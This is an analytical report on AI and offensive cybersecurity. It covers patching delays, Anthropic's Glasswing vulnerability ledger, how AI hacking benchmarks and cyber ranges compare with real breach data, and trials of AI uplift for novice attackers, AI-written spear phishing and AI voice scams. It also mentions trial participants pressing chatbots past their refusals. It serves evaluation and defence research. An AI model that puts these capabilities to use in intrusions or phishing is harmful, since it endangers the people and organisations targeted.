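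Defenders are slower, and in Verizon's latest data they got worse. Across more than 13,000 organisations, victims and non-victims alike had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43 (CyberScoop). That median presumably covers only completed fixes, since organisations left most of the listed flaws at least partly unfixed. Moody's, the credit rating company, found a median of 87 days for known exploited flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Both medians are far longer than the three days that CISA now allows federal agencies in the most dangerous cases.

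Despite the decline, organisations proactively fixed 63.7 million instances of flaws in 2025, about 30% more than in the previous year, but the number of instances rose from 296 million to 527 million, according to Security Point Break (2026). Verizon's report compares the situation to a treadmill that keeps speeding up, according to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), an account from Qualys, which analysed more than a billion patching records for Verizon.

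The most plausible way for AI-discovered software flaws to lead to more break-ins is through slow patching. When defenders use AI to find and publish flaws, organisations have more fixes to install. If they can't keep up, attackers have more known, unpatched flaws to exploit without having to find any themselves.

### Anthropic's ledger of found and fixed flaws

Many of AI's discoveries don't reach the stage of a fix at all. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models so that they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and publishes the running totals. Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for 2 November:

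| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Models proposed a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firms reported it to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

The rows don't form a simple funnel, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without outside review. Maintainers had fixed about 12% of everything reported to them.

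A lower count, 217 fixes, has circulated more widely than the 629. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses the lower count. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, compared it with 4,866 flaws that maintainers had received but that Anthropic's detailed ledger didn't mark as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are the ledger entries with the status "fixed", while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix.

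Both the total number of fixes and how fast it grows depend on which count is used. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes between early September and November. By Anthropic's broader count, maintainers fixed another 208 flaws, on top of the 421 that *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded in September. That is still slow compared with almost 12,000 new findings, though most of those are unreviewed candidates.

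Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck therefore seems wrong to treat the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people found the same flaws after Anthropic did but before it reported them. Eighteen flaws that maintainers fixed before Anthropic reported them are better evidence for VulnCheck's concern.

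The critics have a stronger case about quality. Anthropic's 94.2% confirmation rate applies only to the 17% of findings that outside firms reviewed, and it includes real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, concluded that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic weren't vulnerabilities and that six were low-severity. Among the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated as of September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

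The ledger also leaves out fixes that Glasswing's partners make to their own products. Anthropic said in an early update that the latest release from one partner, Palo Alto Networks, contained over five times as many patches as usual. The ledger therefore shows the bottleneck in open-source software reasonably well, but not everything the project has fixed.

Anthropic says the bottleneck is human review. AI could in principle write the fixes too, but ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did poorly when tested on six complex flaws in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet). Their fixes often closed only some of the routes to a flaw or changed how the software behaved. The six flaws were chosen for difficulty, so the results can't establish a general failure rate, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since.

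### What exploit tests have in common with real attacks

In a hard exploit test, a model must find an unknown flaw or build a working exploit from scratch. Verizon's 31% also includes attackers who run ready-made exploit code against unpatched machines, and the figure can't be broken down to show how many victims were hit by each kind of attack.

Counts of flaws offer a rough substitute, but they disagree. On VulnCheck's list, about three quarters of newly exploited flaws showed no sign of attack until after the day they were published. In Google's much smaller set, zero-days were still the majority in 2026, at 11 of the 18 flaws a month. But VulnCheck also found that 56% of the flaws linked to ransomware in 2025 were first discovered through zero-day attacks. Google's count also uses a different cutoff, the date a fix became public, whereas VulnCheck's three-quarters figure uses the date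 the flaw was published. Still, the pattern makes sense if skilled groups concentrate on valuable business software while a larger number of attackers work through website plugins.

Most break-ins that exploit a software flaw probably reuse an existing exploit. An exploit has to be written only once, and slow patching leaves victims open to it for weeks or years afterwards. But one zero-day campaign can hit hundreds of organisations before a fix exists, so this estimate is a judgment rather than a measurement. Hard exploit tests measure skill at writing exploits, work that a few attackers do and many others later benefit from. They are weak evidence of how well a model could help with reuse, which mostly requires finding exposed machines and running existing code against them.

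AI hacking benchmarks are still relevant. Most published flaws have no exploit code, partly because writing it takes time and attackers already have enough usable flaws. If AI made exploits almost effortless to write, attackers could use flaws that weren't worth the trouble before, and the share of flaws that are exploited might rise above 1.4%.

The data so far show little sign that AI has changed how attackers find and exploit flaws. In VulnCheck's data, the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication was flat in early 2026, and the share exploited by publication day fell. Zero-days in Google's figures rose from 8 to 11 a month, but known flaws made up 4.5 of the 7.5 additional flaws exploited each month. A sustained rise in either of VulnCheck's measures would be good evidence of a change, especially if it appeared in software that attackers used to ignore.

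In Garrity's comparison, attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI, or 1.3%, almost the same as the general rate. The comparison is limited because the AI-credited flaws are ones that researchers found and reported. Criminals who find a flaw with AI don't claim credit in a public catalogue, so only forensic work on their attacks would reveal their discoveries. Google has described one such case, in which an attacker planned a wide-scale attack with a zero-day exploit that Google believes AI helped to develop. Google may have stopped the attack in time.

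Verizon and Mandiant could supply the missing evidence by recording whether a fix and working exploit code were already public at the time of each break-in. If a growing share of break-ins happened before either was public, that would mean real attacks were becoming more like the hard tests.

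## What AI hacking benchmarks contain

Most AI hacking benchmarks are sets of puzzles, collections of known flaws, or simulated networks. Exploit writing plays only a small part in some of the best-known ones. Few benchmarks test breaking in with stolen passwords or deception.

### Puzzle sets

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 capture-the-flag puzzles from four professional-level competitions. Developers and government testers have used it widely.

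| Category | Puzzles | What the player does |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 16 | Recovers a secret by exploiting a badly built or badly used cipher |
| Web security | 8 | Exploits a flaw in a web application |
| Reverse engineering | 6 | Works out what a compiled program does |
| Forensics | 4 | Recovers hidden or deleted information from files or network traffic |
| Miscellaneous | 4 | Exploits flaws that fit no other category |
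| Exploitation | 2 | Takes control of a program or server through a flaw |

The labels understate how many puzzles involve exploits, since the web and cryptography puzzles also depend on flaws. They also omit other methods. In one puzzle, the source files of a login page contain a working username and password. The site also requires one-time codes, so the model has to exploit a programming error to get past them. A real intruder who did this would have used both a leaked password and an exploit.

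Cybench's puzzles still have little in common with the break-ins in the breach statistics. More than half of the puzzles involve reverse engineering or breaking ciphers, and Verizon's chart of entry routes has no category for either.

*NYU CTF Bench* (2024) has similar categories. It contains 200 puzzles from a student competition, but Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, counted only 19 that involve attacking web applications the way a penetration tester would. Penetration testers attack a client's systems with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. They spend more effort on insecure settings and known flaws than on reverse engineering and exploit writing, which matter to security researchers. Puzzle sets reflect the security field as a whole, so Happe and Cito doubt they are a good proxy for penetration testing.

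### Collections of known flaws

Other benchmarks use real flaws from public catalogues. *CVE-Bench* (2025) contains 40 web application flaws, each with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10, and the model has to attack a working copy of each application. Many of the applications manage website content, as WordPress does, and VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws includes many in this kind of software. CVE-Bench's subject matter is therefore fairly close to real exploitation, although including only the most severe flaws makes it less representative.

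*CyberGym* (2025) is much larger, with 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects. The model receives a description of a flaw and the source code from before the fix, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. It doesn't have to break into anything, and turning that input into an exploit that gives an attacker control may take much more work. CyberGym therefore covers part of the work between the publication of a flaw and the first usable exploit.

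The newer *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) gives the model less help. In each of its 920 tasks, the model has to find a flaw, prove that it exists and write a fix. The median project has about 613,000 lines of code, so finding the flaw is hard in itself. The name can mislead, because "end-to-end" here means from finding a flaw to fixing it rather than through all the stages of an intrusion, and a model can complete the tasks without entering a network.

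### Simulated networks

Most academic tests involve only one machine. Of the 18 test environments that Happe and Cito reviewed, 16 gave the model a single computer to attack. In one environment that did have a network, the tasks still targeted individual machines.

*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) criticises the "presumption of guilt" in puzzle tests: the model knows that its target has a flaw. A real attacker often doesn't know which machines are vulnerable, or whether any are. Of the 32 challenges in *PACEbench*, 17 have one vulnerable machine. Seven have several machines, and most of those seven include properly secured ones. In another five, the model has to use one compromised machine to reach the next, and in the last three, a firewall protects the vulnerable application. The benchmark is more realistic than a puzzle set, but every challenge still depends on exploiting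 software flaws.

MHBench has ten networks of 25 to 50 machines each, some based on real breaches. It leaves out Windows, which most company computers run.

*CyScenarioBench* comes closest to what the critics want. Irregular, a company that tests models for developers and governments, builds the benchmark's scenarios from the decisions attackers made in real incidents. The scenarios include insecure settings and simulated employees, some easier to deceive than others. Some scenarios require the model to pick out login details from a recording of a meeting. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't train on them, and its description gives no count of tasks by type, so outsiders can't check how much of the benchmark consists of deception. It is also unclear how closely the simulated employees match real ones, and Irregular acknowledges that no simulation fully reproduces human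 factors.

Ghanem said in February 2025 that AISI's ranges start after entry because there are many ways to get in and the institute wanted to know what a model could do next. At that time, the ranges also didn't test whether a model could manipulate employees after entry.

### Six benchmarks mapped to attackers' tactics

The most detailed public comparison of these tests is in *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*, by Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues from KU Leuven and Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The paper sorts the contents of six benchmarks by the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK. The figures are percentages of each benchmark's tasks.

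| Tactic | MHBench | AutoAttacker | GoAD | 3CB | NYU CTF Bench | AI-Pentest-Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 11 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 47 |
| Resource development | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Initial access | 6 | 17 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| Execution | 3 | 11 | 0 | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| Persistence | 0 | 11 | 0 | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Privilege escalation | 21 | 11 | 0 | 13 | 12 | 15 |
| Defence evasion | 0 | 11 | 0 | 13 | 23 | 0 |
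| Credential access | 7 | 11 | 40 | 7 | 16 | 7 |
| Discovery | 21 | 6 | 40 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Lateral movement | 11 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Collection | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Command and control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Exfiltration | 9 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Impact | 1 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

*Persistence* means keeping access after a restart or a password change, *discovery* means exploring the network from inside, and *lateral movement* means moving from one machine to another.

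The benchmarks differ widely in which attack tactics they test. Nearly half of AI-Pentest-Benchmark is reconnaissance, and 69% is in the three tactics up to and including initial access. In NYU's set, initial access makes up 7% and lateral movement is absent, as expected for puzzles that mostly involve one machine. GoAD, a simulated Windows company network, is 80% credential access and discovery. Two models could therefore rank in one order on GoAD and the opposite order on NYU's puzzles.

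The percentages are less precise than they look. Missotten and colleagues reused the labels that came with five of the benchmarks, but they had to label MHBench from the descriptions in its paper because its code wasn't public. They suspect that NYU's 11% for persistence reflects how its puzzles were labelled, since a puzzle on a single machine offers little chance to keep a foothold in a company. AutoAttacker has only 14 tasks. The mapping also ignores difficulty, so a trivial task counts as much as one that would take an expert all day.

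Missotten and colleagues conclude that the tests give too little weight to what happens after an attacker gets in. They cite an estimate that attackers spend about 80% of their time on lateral movement, but it comes from a security company's 2016 white paper that is no longer online. Even if the estimate is right, the time attackers spend on a stage is a poor guide to how many test tasks should cover it. Their criticism differs from the complaint about low-effort attacks because they want longer and more connected attacks inside networks, which would make the tests harder.

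The mapping can't show whether exploits are overrepresented, because a tactic is an attacker's goal, not the method used to reach it. A phishing email and an exploit against a web server would both count as initial access. Privilege escalation might involve an exploit or a copied administrator password, and in Verizon's data it usually doesn't involve an exploit.

Credential access, which ranges from 7% to 40% across the benchmarks, means taking credentials, usually from machines or accounts that the attacker can already reach. It does not include logging in from outside with a password the attacker already has, which is how the 13% of breaches that Verizon attributes to credential abuse began. A high share therefore doesn't mean that a benchmark covers such break-ins. GoAD, for example, has 40% credential access but no initial access, because the model starts inside the network and collects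 passwords there.

That is still worth testing, because intruders rely heavily on stolen credentials to spread after they get in. But testing it doesn't show whether a model could sort through millions of leaked passwords, find the ones that still work and log in to a thousand companies.

### A test built from observed attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to start from real attacks and work towards a test. They analysed more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of major incidents and Mandiant's data on intrusions. From these they chose seven types of attack:

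- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which floods a service until it stops working
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communication between two parties
- SQL injection, which passes commands to a database through a flaw in a web application
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page that other people visit
- zero-day attacks

The choice of attack types differs from the breach statistics. SQL injection, cross-site scripting and zero-days all depend on software flaws, and credential abuse isn't a separate type.

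The researchers then looked for *bottlenecks*, the stages of each attack that required the most time, effort or expertise from attackers. They used Mandiant's data and experts' estimates of how demanding each stage was compared with the others. A testing company, Pattern Labs, supplied 50 unpublished puzzles that matched the bottlenecks. Some involved finding and exploiting flaws, some involved evading detection, and others simulated an attack on a network.

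Phishing was on the list of attack types, but none of these three kinds of puzzle involves deceiving a person. The published list of techniques in the puzzles also omits phishing, though it includes the use of valid accounts. Looking for bottlenecks helps explain why easy methods get so little space. A step that is already easy, such as logging in with a bought password, isn't a bottleneck, so it is left out even when it is very common. Looking for bottlenecks makes sense for finding where AI could remove an obstacle, but it works less well for easy attacks, where the danger is that AI will repeat them far more often.

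Rodriguez and colleagues partly planned for this by including measures of time, cost and how well a model can repeat a task across many targets in their framework. But the scores they published are success rates.

In the revised paper, an early-2025 model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of the 50 puzzles. It solved six of the ten in the two easiest groups, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. The results by skill were:

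| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and attribution | 40% |
| Developing malware | 30% |
| Gathering information | 11.11% |
| Exploiting flaws | 6.25% |

The number of puzzles for each skill isn't given. If each puzzle belongs to only one group, the only counts that fit all four percentages, 50 puzzles and 11 solutions are 16 for exploitation, 15 for avoiding detection, ten for malware and nine for gathering information. Exploitation would then make up 32% of the test, almost the same as its share of first steps in Verizon's breaches. The similarity is a coincidence, because the first figure is the percentage of puzzles that test exploitation, while Verizon's is the percentage of breaches in which attackers got in that way.

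The gap between 40% and 6.25% rests on little evidence, since it compares six successes out of 15 with one out of 16. The researchers suggest that avoiding detection required fewer long sequences of perfectly typed commands than exploitation did. The exploitation puzzles may also have been harder. All these scores are out of date, as current models are far stronger.

The researchers concluded that AI at the time mainly increased attackers' speed and scale and didn't give them breakthrough abilities. Even this weak model, which failed nearly every exploitation puzzle, could still help attackers work faster and at a larger scale.

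*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) reviewed the field a year later and found that benchmarks still didn't cover every stage of an attack. It recommended collecting real attacks for each stage and building tests from them.

### Benchmarks beside breaches

The table below sets Verizon's figures beside the contents of the benchmarks. Few of the rows allow a direct comparison.

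| Category | Share of breaches | Share of benchmark tasks | Can they be matched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaw as the way in | 31% | CVE-Bench 100%; CyberGym 100%; Cybench 25% (web and exploitation) | Roughly for CVE-Bench; CyberGym stops before any break-in, and the Cybench figure is a nearest fit |
| Credential abuse as the way in | 13% | No such category in these three | Yes, as a gap |
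| Phishing or pretexting as the way in | 22% | No such category in these three; share unknown in CyScenarioBench | Yes, as a gap |
| Stolen credentials at any stage | 36% | Credential access: 7% to 40% in the six mapped benchmarks | No; one figure counts use and the other counts theft |
| Misconfiguration | About 1%, an undercount | No separate category in these three | No |
| Rarer or unknown ways in | 34% | None | No |
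| Cryptography, reverse engineering, forensics and miscellaneous | No such category | Cybench 75% | No |

The percentages are also calculated differently. A breach has one first step, so the shares for the different ways in add up to 100%. The 36% comes from a count in which one breach can appear under several headings. In the KU Leuven mapping, each benchmark's shares add up to 100% across all stages of an attack, so a low figure for initial access may only mean that the benchmark covers many other stages.

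One gap remains despite these problems. The most widely used public benchmarks have no category for credential abuse, phishing or pretexting, which together began 35% of the breaches in Verizon's data. The mix of tasks therefore does differ from the mix of real break-ins in how attackers get in. But "too many exploits" is a poor description of the difference. CVE-Bench consists entirely of exploits because it is meant to test exploitation, and Cybench has more cryptography tasks than any other kind. Developers run several tests together, so the important problem is that adding another public test of the usual kind does little to fill the gap.

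### Why the tests look like this

The simplest reason for using flags is that they can be scored automatically, so evaluators can run hundreds of attempts without reading them. Liu and colleagues add that a model can't pass a flag-based task by falsely reporting success. All 19 papers in Happe and Cito's review recorded whether a task succeeded or failed, but only six of the 18 prototype systems came with a more detailed analysis of progress.

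The difficulty of scoring better explains why benchmarks lack deception than why they lack passwords, since an evaluator could easily hide a password in a folder and check whether the model logs in with it. Benchmarks more likely leave out such tasks because they would be too easy to show differences between strong models. Happe and Cito describe Happe's earlier research, which used a practice machine with many weaknesses. The models kept taking the same simple routes, so the researchers replaced the machine with a set of machines that each had one type of weakness. This gave them better information about each skill, but it removed the choice between easy and hard routes that real attackers have.

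Missotten and colleagues note that phishing is difficult to simulate reliably, and trials with real people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat for every new model. Ghanem said AISI's cyber team did fewer phishing and fraud trials because there was already good evidence of the risk and the team's skills suited other work. This is a reasonable way to divide up research, but it means that the better established a cheap attack is, the less likely it is to appear in the tests.

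The law also limits evaluators, who may attack only systems that they own or have permission to attack. Research on people generally requires consent or ethical review. Evaluators can't test credential abuse by trying real stolen passwords on real companies. They can create accounts on a simulated network, but then they also decide how many passwords have leaked and how many still work, and the success rate would depend heavily on those choices.

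Puzzles are also easy to get, because competitions publish them, often with solutions. Hundreds of people have already tried them, so evaluators can compare an AI's results with human ones. But competition organisers want to entertain the players. Ghanem pointed out that much of the work in a real attack, such as patient exploration with many false leads, would be valuable to test but is too boring for a competition.

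Tests are also cleaner than reality because a good experiment gives the same result when repeated. Real exploits sometimes fail at random or crash the target, and real networks have employees doing their jobs and defenders who react. Happe and Cito recommend keeping more of these conditions in the tests, although they make the results harder to interpret.

### The case for hard tasks

Defenders of the current mix can accept most of this. They want to find out how far a model's ability extends before criminals do. Zhang and colleagues argue that well-chosen puzzles are effective proxies for real hacking skills. They measured difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve each puzzle, which ranged from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In their original tests, models working without hints solved no puzzle that had taken people more than 11 minutes, but most attempts at the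 easier ones succeeded. The time people needed was therefore a good guide to what the models could do, and the hardest puzzles left a lot of room to measure progress.

CyberGym offers better evidence that such tests measure a real-world skill. *CyberGym* (Wang, 2026) reports that the work led to the discovery of 34 zero-days and 18 incomplete fixes in actual software. The best systems then solved only about 20% of the benchmark. A rising score would have been a useful early sign of this year's surge in newly found flaws, but a poorer guide to break-ins, since the number of exploited flaws has grown more slowly.

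Testing models on very hard attacks can give early warning, because a model that can carry them out can probably help with many easy ones too. But a low score doesn't show that a model is safe, since bulk phishing and password reuse require much less ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 6.25% on exploitation, yet its own developer thought models of that generation could make attackers faster.

### Saturation in 2026

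The case for hard tasks also depends on the tasks staying hard. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the original Cybench tests with 17.5%. By April 2026, about 20 months later, Claude Mythos Preview had a perfect score, and Anthropic now considers the benchmark saturated, so it can no longer provide a warning about the strongest models.

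Leading models also score highly on other public tests, often solving more than 80% of the tasks in NYU's set, Cybench and CyberGym, according to *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The article adds that these scores come mostly from work on single machines. In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security company depthfirst argues that CyberGym's standard version is already saturated even though systems haven't reached 100%, partly because some of the remaining failures don't clearly reflect a lack of ability.

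In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, called public benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". He said the company's agents, with extra training and help from human experts, had passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, so it has a reason to dismiss free tests, but scores from other sources support his claim.

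Saturation helped make Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 look similar in early comparisons, although the released Mythos was much better at developing exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that scores on many of the tests were close to the maximum, and that some comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos.

High scores can also overstate ability if a model saw the test material in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this and notes that scores can understate ability too, because outside testers have sometimes got stronger results from a model than its developer did by giving it better supporting software.

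Old tests that the top models have saturated can still separate cheaper models, which mass attackers are likely to use. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models a deliberately simple agent program. On a single attempt, the models solved between 14.5% and 30.4% of NYU's puzzles. On CVE-Bench they scored between 13% and 26%, depending on the model and on whether the flaw was presented as unknown or known. However, these scores measure skill at puzzles and exploits, not at the simple attacks that a cheap model might carry out in bulk.

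Test designers have mostly responded with harder tests. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding defenders who can detect and counter an attack, though it notes that this costs much more and makes the result depend on the defenders' skill. AISI has built harder ranges with the National Cyber Security Centre, but models may soon solve these too. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the hardest one, Zero Energy, but the newer GPT-6 Astra has already solved it. Harder ranges make it possible to rank the best models again, but they don't fill the gap in testing deception and credential abuse unless designers deliberately add those methods.

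### CrowdStrike's 69%

The security company CrowdStrike made the best-known version of the complaint in *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, published in August 2026. CrowdStrike accepts Verizon's finding that exploited flaws are the most common way in, at 31% of breaches, but points out that the other 69% begin in other ways. It argues that flaw-finding gets so much attention because it is easy to score, since a flaw either exists or doesn't.

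The 69% figure is too high as a measure of what exploit tests miss. It includes the third of Verizon's breaches that began in rarer or unknown ways, and some of the unknown cases could have involved exploits. Exploit tests still miss the 35% of breaches that began with deception or credential abuse.

CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest in the argument. It says that useful tests need data from real intrusions, which it collects from its customers and AI developers lack, and it offers its own services as the solution. It also says that public benchmarks suffer from "agenda capture", meaning that they reflect their designers' priorities, but this objection applies equally to any benchmark CrowdStrike designs.

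Most of its proposals concern defence. They include tests of whether AI can spot the misuse of an account, investigate suspicious activity and help security teams respond. These tests would help a company choose a security product, but they wouldn't measure how many more accounts a criminal could break into with the same model.

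## Experiments on novices, phishing and weakly defended networks

A benchmark score doesn't show whether an untrained person could use the model to break into something, which matters more for cheap attacks. An experiment RAND published in June 2026 suggests that the person's skill hardly matters any more, at least for capture-the-flag challenges. The researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a set of these challenges and prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking. The agent, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved each challenge in under an hour. The whole set cost less than $20 in model usage, and the researchers stepped in only when a process froze.

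### The same challenges with people

RAND already had data on how people did on these challenges. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomised trial commissioned by AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three chains of challenges, each imitating a complete attack. Half could use the chatbots of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI.

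Almost nobody finished the harder chains in the eight hours they had, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Few of the differences were statistically significant.

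That is weaker evidence against uplift than it sounds. If novices made up half the sample, about 39 of them worked with AI and 39 without, and the margin of error on the difference between the groups could be as wide as 22 points. A trial of that size could easily miss an 18-point gain, which would matter a great deal to criminals. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, so those results couldn't show much either. The chatbots also had their safeguards on. Half of the people with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

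RAND's second study used newer models, let the AI run commands itself instead of advising a person, and replaced the novices with RAND's own researchers. RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges, but the second study didn't test any novices. The conclusion is plausible because the researchers' prompts supplied no expertise, but a beginner might not recognise a frozen process or know when the agent had gone wrong.

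Some of the reported times and costs may also be a little too low for an untouched target. RAND saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. RAND treats this as a warning about victims who never fully clean up after an intrusion, and that seems right.

### Smaller steps and more skilled people

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues designed eight simple tasks that a "script kiddie" (slang for an unskilled attacker who relies on other people's code) might realistically try. They used a finer measure than RAND did, counting how many steps each person completed. Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts, some with code written by mid-2025 models and some with only the internet. Those with the AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71).

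The gain appeared in seven of the eight tasks. But it was no longer statistically significant when Che and colleagues combined the results task by task. In that analysis, a randomly chosen person with AI code had a 59% chance of doing better than one without it, where 50% would mean no effect.

Weaker participants closed an average of 47% of their gap to the best ones. Some of that may be regression to the mean, since people who do badly once tend to do better the next time anyway. The novices in RAND's trial also seemed to gain more than the technical participants. Both trials therefore suggest that less skilled people gain more, but neither is firm evidence.

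Data from a hacking contest suggest the opposite. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. Across all skill levels, the AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks. Among elite teams the figure rose to 4.1 times, while less skilled teams got weaker results. The comparison wasn't randomised, and the teams that used agents may have differed from the others in many ways, so it can't show that AI made beginners worse, as the headline implies. The results are consistent with the idea that, in early 2026, getting the most from an agent still took skill.

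A trial with people who already knew how to attack networks found a much larger effect. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, matched 40 participants into 20 pairs by penetration-testing experience. In each pair, one person chosen at random could use an AI coding agent running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same simulated network.

| | With AI | Without AI | Agent alone, one run |
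|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |

All 40 people got into the internet-facing part of the network. Most of those who got further had AI, but the highest individual score, 158, went to someone working without it.

In its own run, the agent outscored the average person in either group but never reached the internal network, so its score alone would have overstated how far it could break in. This was one run of one model, and stronger models have since taken over whole networks by themselves. The result still shows how a test scored on the number of weaknesses found can rank attackers differently from one scored on getting inside.

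### AI-written phishing and scam calls

The trials so far mostly concern technical skill. The most useful controlled comparison for deception is a 2024 study by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They sent emails to 101 volunteers and recorded who clicked on a link. Spear phishing is phishing written for a particular person, and the AI system gathered public information about each target before it wrote.

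| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with some human help | 56% |

With about 25 people per group, the higher figures each have a margin of error of around 20 points. The trial is too small to show that AI was exactly as good as the experts, but it leaves little doubt that personalised emails written by AI work better than generic ones. It also suggests that AI can remove most of the human labour from an attack that used to require an expert to spend time on every victim.

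In 2023, IBM's security staff tested two phishing emails on employees of a healthcare company. Fourteen per cent clicked on the one written by people and 11% on the one written by ChatGPT. The human version took about 16 hours to prepare and ChatGPT's took five minutes. If those figures carried over to a real campaign, ChatGPT would greatly increase a criminal's throughput without adding any capability, since its email was only slightly less effective and took less than a hundredth of the labour.

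None of these click rates can be used directly in a risk estimate. In Verizon's data on simulated attacks, people fell for only 1.4% of emails. The gap between 54% and 1.4% depends on who receives the message, how closely it fits them and what counts as success. The ratio of AI to human click rates probably carries over to other settings better than the rates themselves, but nobody has shown that it holds for the models of late 2026.

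Newer studies mostly collect opinions. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group rated AI-written emails based on public social media data, and another rated emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that collects phishing reports. Participants found the AI-written emails less suspicious. Among these 35 emails, suspicion correlated negatively with personalisation (−0.49) and sender credibility (−0.44). Seven of the ten most suspicious emails had weak personalisation, compared with two of the ten least suspicious.

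The AI emails were both machine-written and tailored to a person, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of AI writing from the effect of tailoring. A skilled human who tailored the emails might have done just as well. People also behave differently when a researcher asks them to judge an email than when they open one at work.

Voice phishing was the most common way into the cloud systems that Mandiant investigated, so scam calls matter more than their share of the research suggests. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo et al., 2024) tested an AI caller on 240 participants. Many gave it sensitive information, including some whom the researchers had warned about such calls. The experiment shows that an AI caller can work, but without human callers for comparison, it doesn't show whether AI does better than a person.

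*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) compares human and AI voices using the opening seconds of scam calls. But listeners only judged the recordings, and no caller asked them for anything. Besides sounding convincing, the help-desk impostors in Mandiant's cases had to answer questions and keep their story consistent until someone reset a password.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's ranges come closer to a whole attack on a company, although they include no people. AISI estimates that one of them, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed it for the first time in April 2026, and AISI recorded an average of 22 out of 32 steps over ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Another range, Cooling Tower, imitates an attack on industrial equipment, and Zero Energy imitates a better-defended research company.

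| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
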